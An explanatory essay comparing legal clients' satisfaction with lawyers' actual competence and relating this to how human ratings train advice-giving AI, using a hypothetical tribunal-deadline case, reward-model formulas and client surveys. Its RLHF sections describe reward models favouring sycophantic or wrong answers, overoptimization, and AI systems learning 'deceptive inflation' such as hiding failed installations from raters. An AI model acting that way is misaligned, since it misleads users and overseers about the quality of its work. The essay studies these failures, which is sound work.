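# Client satisfaction, legal competence and the reward signals used to train advice-giving AI

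## What client satisfaction, legal competence and a reward signal are

Client satisfaction is a client's own rating of a lawyer's service, which firms and researchers usually collect by survey at or after the end of the matter. Legal competence, or technical quality, is whether the advice and the work are legally correct, complete and suited to the client's problem, as judged by a qualified reviewer. Researchers have compared the two since at least the 1970s. Clients can usually say how a lawyer treated them but often cannot tell whether the advice was right. The same problem may affect language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because the companies that build them train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. A reward signal is the score that this training adjusts a model to increase.

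### The deadline case

In a hypothetical case, an employer in England dismisses a warehouse worker without notice on 28 September 2026, after five years in the job. She thinks the dismissal was unfair, and two weeks later she asks two advisers how long she has to bring a claim in an employment tribunal. For now, the advisers could be either people or language models.

A kind adviser tells her how sorry they are, explains in plain words what a tribunal does, and says she has until 27 March 2027, which leaves time to finish the employer's internal appeal before she decides anything. A curt adviser sends two lines with no greeting, saying that the last day is 27 December 2026 and that the appeal does not extend it.

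The curt adviser is right. According to Acas, the public body that conciliates in British workplace disputes, the limit for most tribunal claims is now six months minus a day, but only for problems that arose on or after 1 October 2026. For earlier problems it is usually three months minus a day. The worker lost her job three days before the longer limit took effect, and an internal appeal does not pause the limit. Notifying Acas does, if she does it in time. If she trusts the kind adviser and contacts Acas in February, a judge may still accept the claim, but tribunals enforce the limits strictly in most cases.

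The kind adviser's mistake is understandable, because the six-month limit is a real rule and the dismissal falls just outside it. A worker who checked the answer quickly would find six months in Acas's list of recent changes to employment law, and would have to read on to learn that the old limit might still apply to her.

### Manner, technical quality, outcome and satisfaction

Manner is the warmth, attention, clarity, confidence and respect with which an adviser delivers advice. The kind adviser clearly has the better manner. The curt adviser's two lines are better on technical quality. They are correct, but incomplete because they leave out Acas.

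These terms are fairly close to the ones regulators use. Sullivan (2011), in *Quality in legal services*, a literature review for the body that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, divides quality into technical competence, service competence and the utility of the advice to the client. Manner is the part of service competence that shows in the exchange itself (Sullivan's category also includes things like convenient opening hours). Utility belongs mostly with technical quality here, because even accurate advice is not good advice if it does not fit the client's problem. Sullivan also noted that there was no accepted benchmark for a high-quality legal service. Technical quality therefore always means quality in some reviewer's judgment, and reviewers can disagree, though a filing date is among the easiest things to judge.

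The outcome is what the client ends up with, and it depends on the facts and on luck as well as on competence. The worker could follow the curt adviser, file in November and still lose because the employer had a good reason to dismiss her. She could also follow the kind adviser and do well, if a friend persuaded her to ring Acas in November and the employer settled within a fortnight, so that the wrong date never mattered.

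Outcome is therefore a poor measure of competence, at least in any single case. Rosenthal pointed out in *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers* (1976) that few kinds of legal work produce a clear win or loss, and that it would be wrong to judge a lawyer in a commercial negotiation by whether the merger went through. His earlier study of injury claims in Manhattan tried to address the problem. He wrote up the facts of each claim, and five experienced negligence specialists put a dollar value on it without knowing what the client had recovered. In 44 of 57 cases, the client had received less than the panel's average. This method removes much of the effect of the facts, but not of luck, and it depends on the panel's judgment. Such a common shortfall could mean that the lawyers were weak or that the panellists were optimistic.

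Satisfaction is the client's own verdict, and it depends partly on the outcome. In one survey that Sullivan cites, 92% of people who won at a court or tribunal regarded the process as fair, compared with 18% of the rest. But *He did everything he possibly could for me…* (Melville, Stephen and colleagues, 2012) points to a large body of research in which litigants were content with the result and still thought the process unfair, or the reverse. Satisfaction is best understood as a mix of the adviser's manner, the outcome and as much of the technical quality as the client can recognise.

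Client satisfaction is also usually high. In the 2026 survey by the Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents users of lawyers in England and Wales, 90% were satisfied with the service and 91% with the outcome, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Consumers the ‘elephant in the room’ in client account debate* (2026). Neither figure measures whether the advice was correct. Ratings also depend on when clients are asked. Our warehouse worker would probably give the kind adviser top marks in October and very low ones in April.

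### Legal advice as a credence good

Economists call services like this credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot reliably judge their quality even after using them. A buyer can judge a search good before paying and an experience good after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the idea of a credence good to a 1973 article by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, whose typical example was repair work. After a repair, a car's owner can see whether it runs, but if it does, the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment.

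Most of that literature is about cheating, meaning needless repairs, skimped repairs and bills for work that nobody did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly set aside the possibility that some experts are less able than others. With legal advice and language models, that possibility is the main worry. The kind adviser doesn't want to deceive anyone, but an honest error is as hard for the buyer to detect as a dishonest one.

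Not all legal work is a credence good. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, acknowledged in its 2016 *Legal services market study* that clients can judge some legal services after buying them, but cannot judge others even then. This is partly because clients lack practice. Most people seek a lawyer's help only once or twice in their lives, as Melville and colleagues note. Clients also tend to assume that any qualified lawyer knows the law, so they don't look for mistakes.

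Lack of comparison, the usual third item on this list, has become less common. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Legal services and regulation in a modern market place* (2016) found that only 22% of consumers had compared two or more providers. Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services* (2025) reports that 44% shopped around in the Consumer Panel's 2025 survey, up from 28% in 2019. But shopping around mostly means comparing prices and reputations before hiring a lawyer, not putting the same legal question to two lawyers and comparing their answers. Even if our warehouse worker did that, they would have two dates and not know which was right.

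Some legal errors come to light sooner than others, and some may never do so. A missed deadline surfaces within months and is hard to overlook. Rosenthal observed that when American courts found lawyers negligent, it was nearly always for an omission like this, such as letting a limitation period run out. Errors of drafting or judgment are harder to notice. A badly drafted will harms the intended beneficiaries, but only after the client has died. A client whose settlement is 30% too low sees no sign of the error.

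Clients tend to catch problems that any reader could catch. In a 2011 survey of 1,275 dissatisfied clients that Sullivan describes, 38% complained of mistakes, and the example given is a misspelt name on a will. Only 15% complained of poor advice. If anything, the deadline case overstates what clients can judge, because the worker eventually finds out, although too late to do much about it.

### How ratings become training

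A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of writing. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful, so developers then train it on judgments of its answers. In the basic method, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. The records of these choices are called preference data.

People cannot read and compare the millions of answers that training gets through. Developers therefore train another model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It gives each answer a number, r, and the standard formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

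P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 100 raters see the two answers about the deadline and 70 pick the kind one. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the kind answer about 0.85 higher than the curt one, since ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. The fit depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

In the last stage the advice model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model is trustworthy only on text fairly like the text it learned from. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the advice model directly from the comparisons. The human choices matter just as much there.)

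The preference data don't record why the 70 chose as they did. Some may have liked the warmth, some the plain explanation, and some may have believed the March date. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to reward whatever winning answers tend to have in common. Warmth can recur in answers on any subject, unlike one particular wrong date. Correctness can recur too and is rewarded in the same way, but only to the extent that raters notice when it is missing. The simple formal model that comes next addresses how much they need to notice.

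A rater's position differs somewhat from a client's. The rater sees two answers side by side, which clients rarely do, and may have time to look things up. Unlike a client, the rater has no job at stake, finishes in minutes and never learns how the case turned out. Winning or losing therefore can't distort the rating as it distorts client satisfaction, but the rater also lacks the one piece of evidence that would show when a kind adviser has given bad advice.

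### Where the reward comes from in 2026

As of 2026, developers get reward signals from comparisons by paid raters, feedback from ordinary users, expert-written rubrics and automatic checks. They commonly combine these sources, and the leading companies publish little about the proportions. The four sources would score the deadline case very differently.

Paid raters may be lay raters, who have no professional training in the subject of the advice, or expert raters, who do. An employment lawyer would probably spot the wrong date, and a lay rater might if they read Acas's page to the end.

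The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is the closest equivalent of a client satisfaction survey. The person pressing it has the problem and knows whether the answer was clear and addressed their question. But they press it right after reading the answer, when a kind answer looks best.

A rubric is a list of specific criteria, usually written by experts, against which a grader, often another language model, scores an answer. For the warehouse worker, an employment lawyer might list the correct last day, the need to notify Acas, and the warning that an internal appeal does not extend the limit. A sympathetic answer with the wrong date would not earn the point for the date. A rubric is limited by its author's knowledge, and it can go out of date. If the lawyer wrote "three months minus a day" into a general rubric in September 2026 and never revised it, the grader would mark down a correct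 six-month answer to someone dismissed that November.

An automatic check scores an answer without anyone judging it. A short program could calculate the last day from the date of dismissal and compare it with the date in the answer. This costs little, and the answer's charm can't affect the result. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where many answers can be checked this way, better than law, where fewer can. A program can test whether a date is right or a cited case exists, but not whether the employer acted fairly.

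### Good manner as part of good advice

Training should not ignore an adviser's manner, because a client who is not heard may not disclose relevant facts. Rosenthal puts getting those facts from the client first among a lawyer's tasks, and warns that a faulty start often undermines everything after it. Suppose that, a week before the dismissal, the warehouse worker had told her manager she was pregnant. She could then have a discrimination claim as well as one for unfair dismissal, and Acas cautions that time limits get complicated when a problem covers both. But she may not realise that this matters, or may not want to confide it to someone who writes two-line messages. The curt adviser, who was right about the date, might never hear the decisive fact.

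Listening and explaining can improve legal advice, but reassurance can also replace an explanation that would have let the client see a problem. Rosenthal quotes a 1965 Wisconsin Bar Association pamphlet that urged lawyers to give simple instructions without explaining their reasoning, because the client would "feel better and more secure". He argued instead that a competent lawyer sets out the options with their likely benefits and drawbacks, then settles the strategy together with the client. Clients might give both kinds of lawyer the same satisfaction score.

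For both lawyers and language models, the first question to ask of the evidence is how far ratings by people who take advice follow manner rather than correctness when the two conflict. The second is what could correct for that without discarding what those people can judge well, such as whether anyone listened to them and whether they understood the answer.

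## When ratings favour manner over correctness: a simple model

Economists explained why good advice can go unrewarded long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) studied sellers who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure. If buyers can't check the diagnosis, a seller attracts no extra customers by getting it right, because buyers choose based on what they can see, such as price, speed and manner.

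Reputation is a doubtful remedy because it depends on the judgments of the same buyers. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) tested several remedies in a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for inadequate service had a large effect, while letting them build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is much closer to a reputation system than to liability.

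### Paying for the part that shows

People might still do the unrewarded part of a job well if no other part were rewarded either. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only one part of a job. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

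In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured task (2), and the employer chooses a bonus for the measured one. The best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the worker puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as the worker puts more effort into it. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should cut the bonus, possibly below zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should raise the bonus. The theory is therefore an argument against strong rewards for measurable work only when the tasks compete.

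In one example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should then pay a fixed wage, with no bonus for finishing on time. Ratings of advice, by contrast, measure courtesy but may not measure correctness.

The analogy with language models is imperfect in two ways. First, a language model has no working day to divide between warmth and correctness, and an answer can have both. They conflict when the truth is unwelcome or uncertain, or when the warmest available answer happens to be wrong. Second, a fixed wage works for the builder under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some good work without a bonus. The equivalent for a language model would be no training on ratings, which would discard even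 the ratings of qualities that raters judge well.

### The deadline case in numbers

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, converts reward scores into choice probabilities. It can also describe a single rater. If answer A is worth v units more than answer B to a rater, the chance that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−v). That is 50% when v is 0, 73% when v is 1 and 12% when v is −2.

Suppose that the kind, wrong answer about the tribunal deadline is 1 unit better in manner than the curt, correct one, and that the error costs it 3 units with any rater who notices. (These numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.) A rater who misses the error sees the kind answer as 1 unit better. A rater who notices sees it as 1 − 3 = −2, or 2 units worse. Their chances of picking the wrong answer are:

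- error missed: 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.731
- error noticed: 1 / (1 + e^2) = 0.119

If a share q of raters (the detection rate) notices the error, the wrong answer wins (1 − q) × 0.731 + q × 0.119 of comparisons.

- At q = 20%: 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.585 + 0.024, or about 61%.
- At q = 80%: 0.2 × 0.731 + 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.146 + 0.095, or about 24%.
- Break-even: 0.731 − 0.612q = 0.5, so q = 0.231 / 0.612, or about 38%.

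A reward model that fits the choices at 20% detection will score the wrong answer ln(0.61/0.39) ≈ 0.44 higher than the correct one. At 80% detection, it will score the wrong answer about 1.14 lower. But the worker loses 3 units by missing her deadline whether or not any rater noticed the error, so the correct answer is 2 units better in both cases.

The break-even rate depends on how big the advantage in manner is and how bad the error looks to those who see it:

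| Manner advantage of the wrong answer | Break-even detection rate if the error costs 3 | Break-even detection rate if the error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 32% |
| 2 | 62% | 43% |
| 3 | 100% | 48% |

If the two answers are equally pleasant, raters favour the correct one overall as long as they sometimes detect the error. When the manner advantage is 1, more than tripling the penalty for the error lowers the break-even detection rate only from 38% to 32%, because each rater can cast only one vote against an error, however serious they think it is.

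Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). When raters differ in ways that the data don't record, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but harms the poorer students a lot. Raters who notice a legal error are in the same position as those students.

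The example leaves out at least two things that could increase the wrong answer's share. A confident, friendly answer may lower the detection rate, and raters can see errors that aren't there. A rater who glanced at Acas's list of recent changes might decide that the curt adviser's three months was the mistake. With 20% of raters doing that, 20% noticing the real error and 60% noticing nothing, the wrong answer's share rises from 61% to about 66%. The studies of human raters address how often real raters catch real errors.

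### Why more raters of the same kind don't help

Adding raters reduces random error, but the error here is systematic, so larger panels are wrong more often. With a 20% detection rate, a single rater picks the wrong answer 61% of the time, a majority of three 66% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost 99% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the average value that people place on each answer. They also show that the ranking is correct, roughly, when the unrecorded differences between raters act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Missed legal errors don't meet this condition, because they only make wrong answers look better.

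Using different raters would help. Suppose lay raters notice 20% of errors, employment lawyers notice 95%, and both groups value manner equally. Replacing about 24% of the lay raters with lawyers would raise the pool's average detection rate to the break-even rate of 38%. This would cost less than replacing all of them, but it would only bring the reward gap between the answers to zero, and the real gap is 2 units.

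Another option is to preserve disagreement between raters instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, then judged answers by the bottom of the range. Their data mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was only slightly lower for the cautious version, at 66% compared with 68%. In the deadline case, the bottom of the range would reflect the few raters who noticed the wrong date, but also any who wrongly objected to the right one.

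### Optimising hard against a learned reward

Training on biased scores can make the bias larger in the answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a standard result about where such training ends up in the ideal case. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and the results are rescaled so that they sum to 1.

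If a model starts by giving the kind but wrong answer half the time, and that answer's reward is 0.44 higher than the correct one's, then at β = 1 it gives the wrong answer 61% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. Increasing β amplifies the raters' modest preference, raising the share to 90% at β = 5 and 99% at β = 10. At 80% detection, the same effect favours the correct answer, and β = 5 cuts the wrong answer's share to well under 1%.

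Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way, using questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. Hard optimisation therefore magnifies the reward's existing bias, whether that bias is towards agreement or correction.

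A second problem arises even if the raters are always right, because a reward model only approximates their judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

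When they simply picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the one above). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the peak loses the whole gain. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the more usual way to train on a reward, gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

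Gao and colleagues' most likely explanation for the fall is that the reward model is scoring answers unlike any it was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule fails. Warmth could plausibly follow the same pattern, starting as a sign of a careful adviser and ending up rewarded in place of care.

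Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for truth. A correction for length did not remove the effect and may have worsened it.

More data does help with this second problem, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. They advise letting K grow in line with log M, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

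But both studies generate their labels from a gold reward, which the experiments treat as the truth. The labels may contain random errors, as some of Aouad and colleagues' do, but they are not systematically biased against that truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, including cases where labellers choose answers that only appear to match their intent. That mismatch is the problem in the deadline case. If raters favour the March date, more comparisons let a developer optimise further towards March with less risk of misreading the raters.

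### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters in the worked example either notice the error or don't. A more sophisticated rater would allow for the possibility that they might be missing something. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse such raters in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Each rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose the work with the higher expected value under that belief, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

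They prove that, even with infinite comparisons, standard training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which need not be the best behaviour. (The proof assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater.) When the two differ, the trained system must do at least one of two things compared with an ideal one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate its work by more, and it looks better as a result.
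- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate its work by less, but the work itself is worse, because impressing them had a cost.

Their two examples involve an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log, and they show that a rater can be too trusting or too suspicious. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, the assistant learns to hide failed installations. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants.

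A lay rater of legal advice sees the whole answer but not the law behind it, which has much the same effect. Deceptive inflation would be stating the March date without qualification when the honest answer was "check this with Acas". Overjustification would be adding excessive case citations to a correct date. Neither requires an intention to deceive.

General suspicion doesn't help much either. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that the March date is wrong, and has no doubt about the other date, would mark the kind answer down by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units and still pick it 60% of the time. A rater who doubts both dates equally would mark both answers down by the same amount and choose between them on manner, as if they had no doubts.

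Developers could try to correct for what raters believe, but Lang and colleagues show that this is possible only in some cases, even if the developer knows those beliefs exactly. In the example with hidden error messages, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values of those two outcomes, and no amount of data can separate them. In the example with long logs, the choices contain enough information to recover the true values. In four small simulations, a learning method that was given the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, and the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues count one of the three as luck. For legal advice, a developer would need to know what lay raters believe about limitation periods, and these beliefs will vary between raters. *Modeling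 Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such belief models further.

### When the model predicts no divergence

Ratings and correctness should agree when errors are easy to see. If raters detect errors at any rate above break-even, the correct answer gets the higher reward, and harder optimisation then helps. If raters see everything relevant, enough comparisons recover the true differences in value, at least in Lang and colleagues' idealised setting. Ratings and correctness should also agree when the wrong answer has no advantage in manner, as in the top row of the table. If the model already gives the correct answer almost every time, there are few wrong answers for a biased reward to promote, although very strong optimisation could still find them.

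Learning the outcome can have the same effect as noticing the error. If raters scored the two answers after a tribunal had rejected the worker's claim as late, nearly all of them would mark down the answer that gave the March date. This only works for errors that eventually surface, so it would not catch a settlement that was 30% too low. It also lets luck affect the rating, since sound advice may score badly if the case is lost.

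The most important exception is when manner and correctness share a cause. An adviser who understands the time limits can probably explain them more clearly, and one who listens may hear the fact that decides the case, so the correct answer also tends to be more pleasant. If the correct answer is 1 unit better in manner, raters prefer it in 73% of comparisons even when none of them notices the error in the other answer, and in 78% when 20% of them do. In this case, Holmstrom and Milgrom would raise the bonus for the measured task.

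A shared cause is less reassuring in training than in a survey of existing advisers, though. Gao and colleagues give the example of answers that are both longer and better because they contain more information. A reward model may learn to reward the length, and optimisation then adds length without information. In the same way, a model could learn to sound clear without learning the law, if sounding clear is easier to learn. So even if a study found that the best-liked lawyers are also the most competent, it could still be a mistake to train a model on how much people like its answers.

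## What legal clients say they value, from surveys and interviews

Clients rarely look for legal mistakes, because they assume any qualified lawyer knows the law. When researchers ask them what makes a good lawyer, they mostly talk about how the lawyer treated them and how the matter turned out.

### What clients praise and complain of

Vanilla Research (2010) studied the question for the Legal Services Consumer Panel in *Quality in Legal Services*, which has the same title as Sullivan's later review. In summer 2010 the agency ran ten discussion groups, with 66 people in total, in five English and Welsh towns and cities. Every participant had used a lawyer in the past two years for a house sale or purchase, a will or a divorce, or expected to within a year.

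The groups named six marks of a good solicitor: empathy, efficient processes, a good outcome, clear explanations, active use of legal knowledge and a professional appearance. They mentioned knowledge less often than the other five. When they did, they mostly wanted solicitors to use it, by asking questions or suggesting alternatives, and talked less about wanting them to know more. They complained about things like solicitors checking emails mid-conversation, or clearly reading the file for the first time when the meeting began. The second complaint is arguably also about technical quality, since a solicitor who hasn't read the file will probably miss something.

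People thought legal knowledge mattered, but they assumed every solicitor had enough of it because they had all passed the exams. "A solicitor has to know the law surely?" said one participant. Many also thought the law was clear-cut, at least for wills and house sales, so any two solicitors would give much the same advice. People who had never used a solicitor gave the same list as people who had, so the list may reflect what the public expects of lawyers more than what clients learn from dealing with one.

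The agency also described four fictional firms, with photographs of their offices and conveyancing fees from £150 to £800, and asked people which they would use. The favourite was a local three-partner firm charging £500. Most people took the lowest fees as a sign of poor service or poor work, but they thought the £800 firm was charging for its smart offices. When the researchers suggested that the higher fee might buy better legal advice, people often asked how the firm could prove it.

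Divorcing clients were an exception. They were more likely to have read up on the law and to know people who had been through a divorce, and they felt more able to tell good advice from bad. Some had changed solicitors halfway through because they thought the advice was poor. Vanilla Research said it could not tell whether these clients were better judges or only felt that they were.

The polling company YouGov later ran three focus groups for the Panel with 25 recent clients, and the findings were similar. According to Legal Futures' *Call for impartial websites on quality of lawyers’ services*, the participants lacked the legal knowledge to assess providers effectively and often relied on "markers" of quality instead.

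Hilary Sommerlad interviewed English legal aid clients for a study published in 2000. As Melville and colleagues summarise it, these clients most appreciated promptness, clear communication and honest advice, and did not focus on legal competence. They wanted a lawyer who was committed to them personally and listened to their views, and they criticised lawyers who were inefficient or gave them no sense of owning the case.

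The Legal Services Commission, which then ran legal aid, was developing quality indicators that mostly counted how often a solicitor performed certain technical tasks. Sommerlad argued that these left out much of what mattered to clients. She did not conclude that clients' views were a poor guide to quality, and she argued that the belief that clients can't judge it had put researchers off talking to them at all. Her criticism is fair, and counting tasks also doesn't show whether the solicitor did them correctly.

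Complaints follow the same pattern as praise. Sullivan reported that a much smaller share of complaints were about poor advice than about delay or a lack of communication. This could mean that poor advice is rarer or that clients are worse at spotting it, and a survey of clients can't show which.

The Legal Services Consumer Panel (2012) recommended that regulators concentrate on the technical quality of advice, which consumers lack the expertise to judge, and leave service more to consumer choice. Participants in Vanilla Research's groups similarly liked the idea of regular competence checks for solicitors, but they were suspicious of peer review, which they thought would serve solicitors' interests.

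### Ratings of communication and ratings of competence

Clients may not rate a lawyer's communication and competence independently, even when a questionnaire asks about each separately. For *The attorney/client relationship*, a master's thesis at the University of Montana, Hill (1993) surveyed 126 recent clients in a small city in the northwestern United States. They rated about 30 details of their attorney's communication, such as eye contact, speaking rate and apparent interest in what the client said. They also rated their satisfaction with the attorney's communication, the attorney's legal competence, the outcome and several other things, on five-point scales.

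Clients who were happier with their attorney's communication also tended to be happier with the attorney's legal competence. The correlation was 0.76, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hill concluded that communication directly affects clients' satisfaction with an attorney's competence, and that it affects their overall satisfaction more than competence does.

Hill's figures don't establish either conclusion. The correlation would look the same if good communicators tended to be better lawyers. Nor do the correlations show which matters more, since overall satisfaction with the attorney had the same correlation, 0.86, with communication as with legal competence. For that, Hill relied on a test involving clients who were more satisfied with one than the other. Its F statistic was 2.85, below the roughly 3.9 needed for significance at the conventional 5% level in a test of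 that size.

A bigger problem, which Hill raises herself, is that every rating in the survey correlated with every other. Clients may have formed a single impression of their attorney and given similar marks on every item. For instance, satisfaction with legal competence had a correlation of 0.62 with composure, which covers things like posture, fluency and not fidgeting. These behaviors are unlikely to track legal knowledge that closely. If clients did answer this way, their ratings of competence add little information to their ratings of manner. The same could happen when a developer asks lay raters to score a model's answers separately for accuracy and tone.

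Hill's sample probably over-represented satisfied clients. She drew 400 names from county court records, found addresses for 150 and got 64 replies, or 16% of the original names. The other 62 clients came from college classrooms and campus offices. When she phoned people who hadn't replied, one said their attorney had told them not to take part, and another said they never wanted to deal with attorneys again.

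Even so, her clients were not especially happy. Legal competence got the highest average rating on the satisfaction list, 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for communication and 2.57 for the likelihood of recommending the attorney. This fits Vanilla Research's finding that people give lawyers credit for knowing the law, but we would also expect it if these attorneys really were better at law than at talking to clients.

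Palmer, Andaleeb and Joyner (2005), in *Evaluating Lawyer Service Quality in Chapter 7 Bankruptcies*, estimated how strongly different qualities in a lawyer predicted client satisfaction. They wrote to 530 people in Pennsylvania whose debts a bankruptcy court had cleared in 1997, and 89 replied. From the answers they built three scales: respect (the lawyer was friendly, polite and sociable), trustworthiness (which included listening and doing the promised work) and competence (the lawyer knew a lot about bankruptcy law and specialised in it). The standardised weights for predicting satisfaction were 0.68 for respect, 0.52 for trustworthiness and 0.36 for competence.

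The statistical method makes the three scales uncorrelated, so squaring each scale's weight gives its share of the variation in satisfaction. The shares are about 47% for respect, 27% for trustworthiness and 13% for clients' opinion of their lawyer's competence.

These ratings were clients' opinions, and nobody checked the lawyers' work. The average score for competence was 6.39 out of 7, and because nearly every client rated it as excellent, it can't explain much of the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied clients. Everyone in the sample had also got the result they went to court for. This holds the outcome roughly constant, which helps in studying the effect of lawyers' manner, but competence might have mattered more to clients whose lawyers had visibly failed them. Five in six clients didn't reply, so the unhappiest may be missing here too.

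### Thirty medical negligence claimants

Melville and colleagues compared clients' accounts with their lawyers' files, which none of these surveys attempted. They interviewed 30 people who had started medical negligence claims between 2006 and 2009, all through one specialist firm in a northern English city. Eleven had claimed over the death of a relative. Sixteen had settled, and 14 had withdrawn on their solicitor's advice.

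Most of the clients were full of praise for their solicitor but said little about the quality of the legal advice. They judged by kindness, regular contact and, to a surprising degree, the amount of paperwork. Almost all had kept their documents, and many took the quantity as proof of hard work. One man recalled a pile at least four feet high and concluded that his solicitor had gone through the case "very, very thoroughly". One woman's solicitor wrote every month, sometimes only to report that there was no news, and she was grateful that she hadn't been forgotten.

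Clients' memories often differed from the files on matters of fact. Most claimants said they had found the firm through friends, family or their own research, but the files recorded only five referrals from friends or family and 14 from other law firms. Some claimants seem to have experienced being referred by another firm as a rejection. Some remembered their solicitor saying that they clearly had a good case, while the correspondence suggested that nobody had promised them anything. A few were aggrieved about costs that the solicitor had explained, according to the file. The files aren't neutral either, because solicitors write them and have good reason to record that they gave a warning.

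The main finding is that most of the claimants who withdrew still believed the hospital had been negligent and were unhappy with the result, but very few blamed their solicitor. Almost all blamed the independent medical expert, who they thought was biased or had not listened. Others blamed a barrister or legal "technicalities".

Many also blamed their own lack of money. When a claim's prospects looked poor, the solicitor wrote to say that legal aid or insurance cover would end, and that continuing would mean paying privately or risking the other side's costs. Claimants tended to remember that they couldn't afford to continue, not that the case was weak. The woman who said that her solicitor "did everything he possibly could for me" had withdrawn her claim, and thought she might have achieved something if it had gone further.

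Melville and colleagues call this deflection, and they argue that solicitors put effort into it because recommendations from past clients bring in new clients. In one file, a solicitor asked a medical expert a question for the client's "peace of mind", despite doubting that it was relevant. In another, a solicitor told a client that the NHS's litigation body was taking a commercial view because that was its job.

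The evidence that clients blamed people other than their solicitors is stronger than the evidence that solicitors encouraged them to. As Melville and colleagues acknowledge, the medical experts had decided most of these claims, so a solicitor who passed on an unfavourable report was telling the client the truth. Getting an answer to a grieving client's question may be good for business, but it is also kind. An earlier team led by Richard Moorhead thought it unlikely that lawyers could appear engaged with their clients while staying disengaged.

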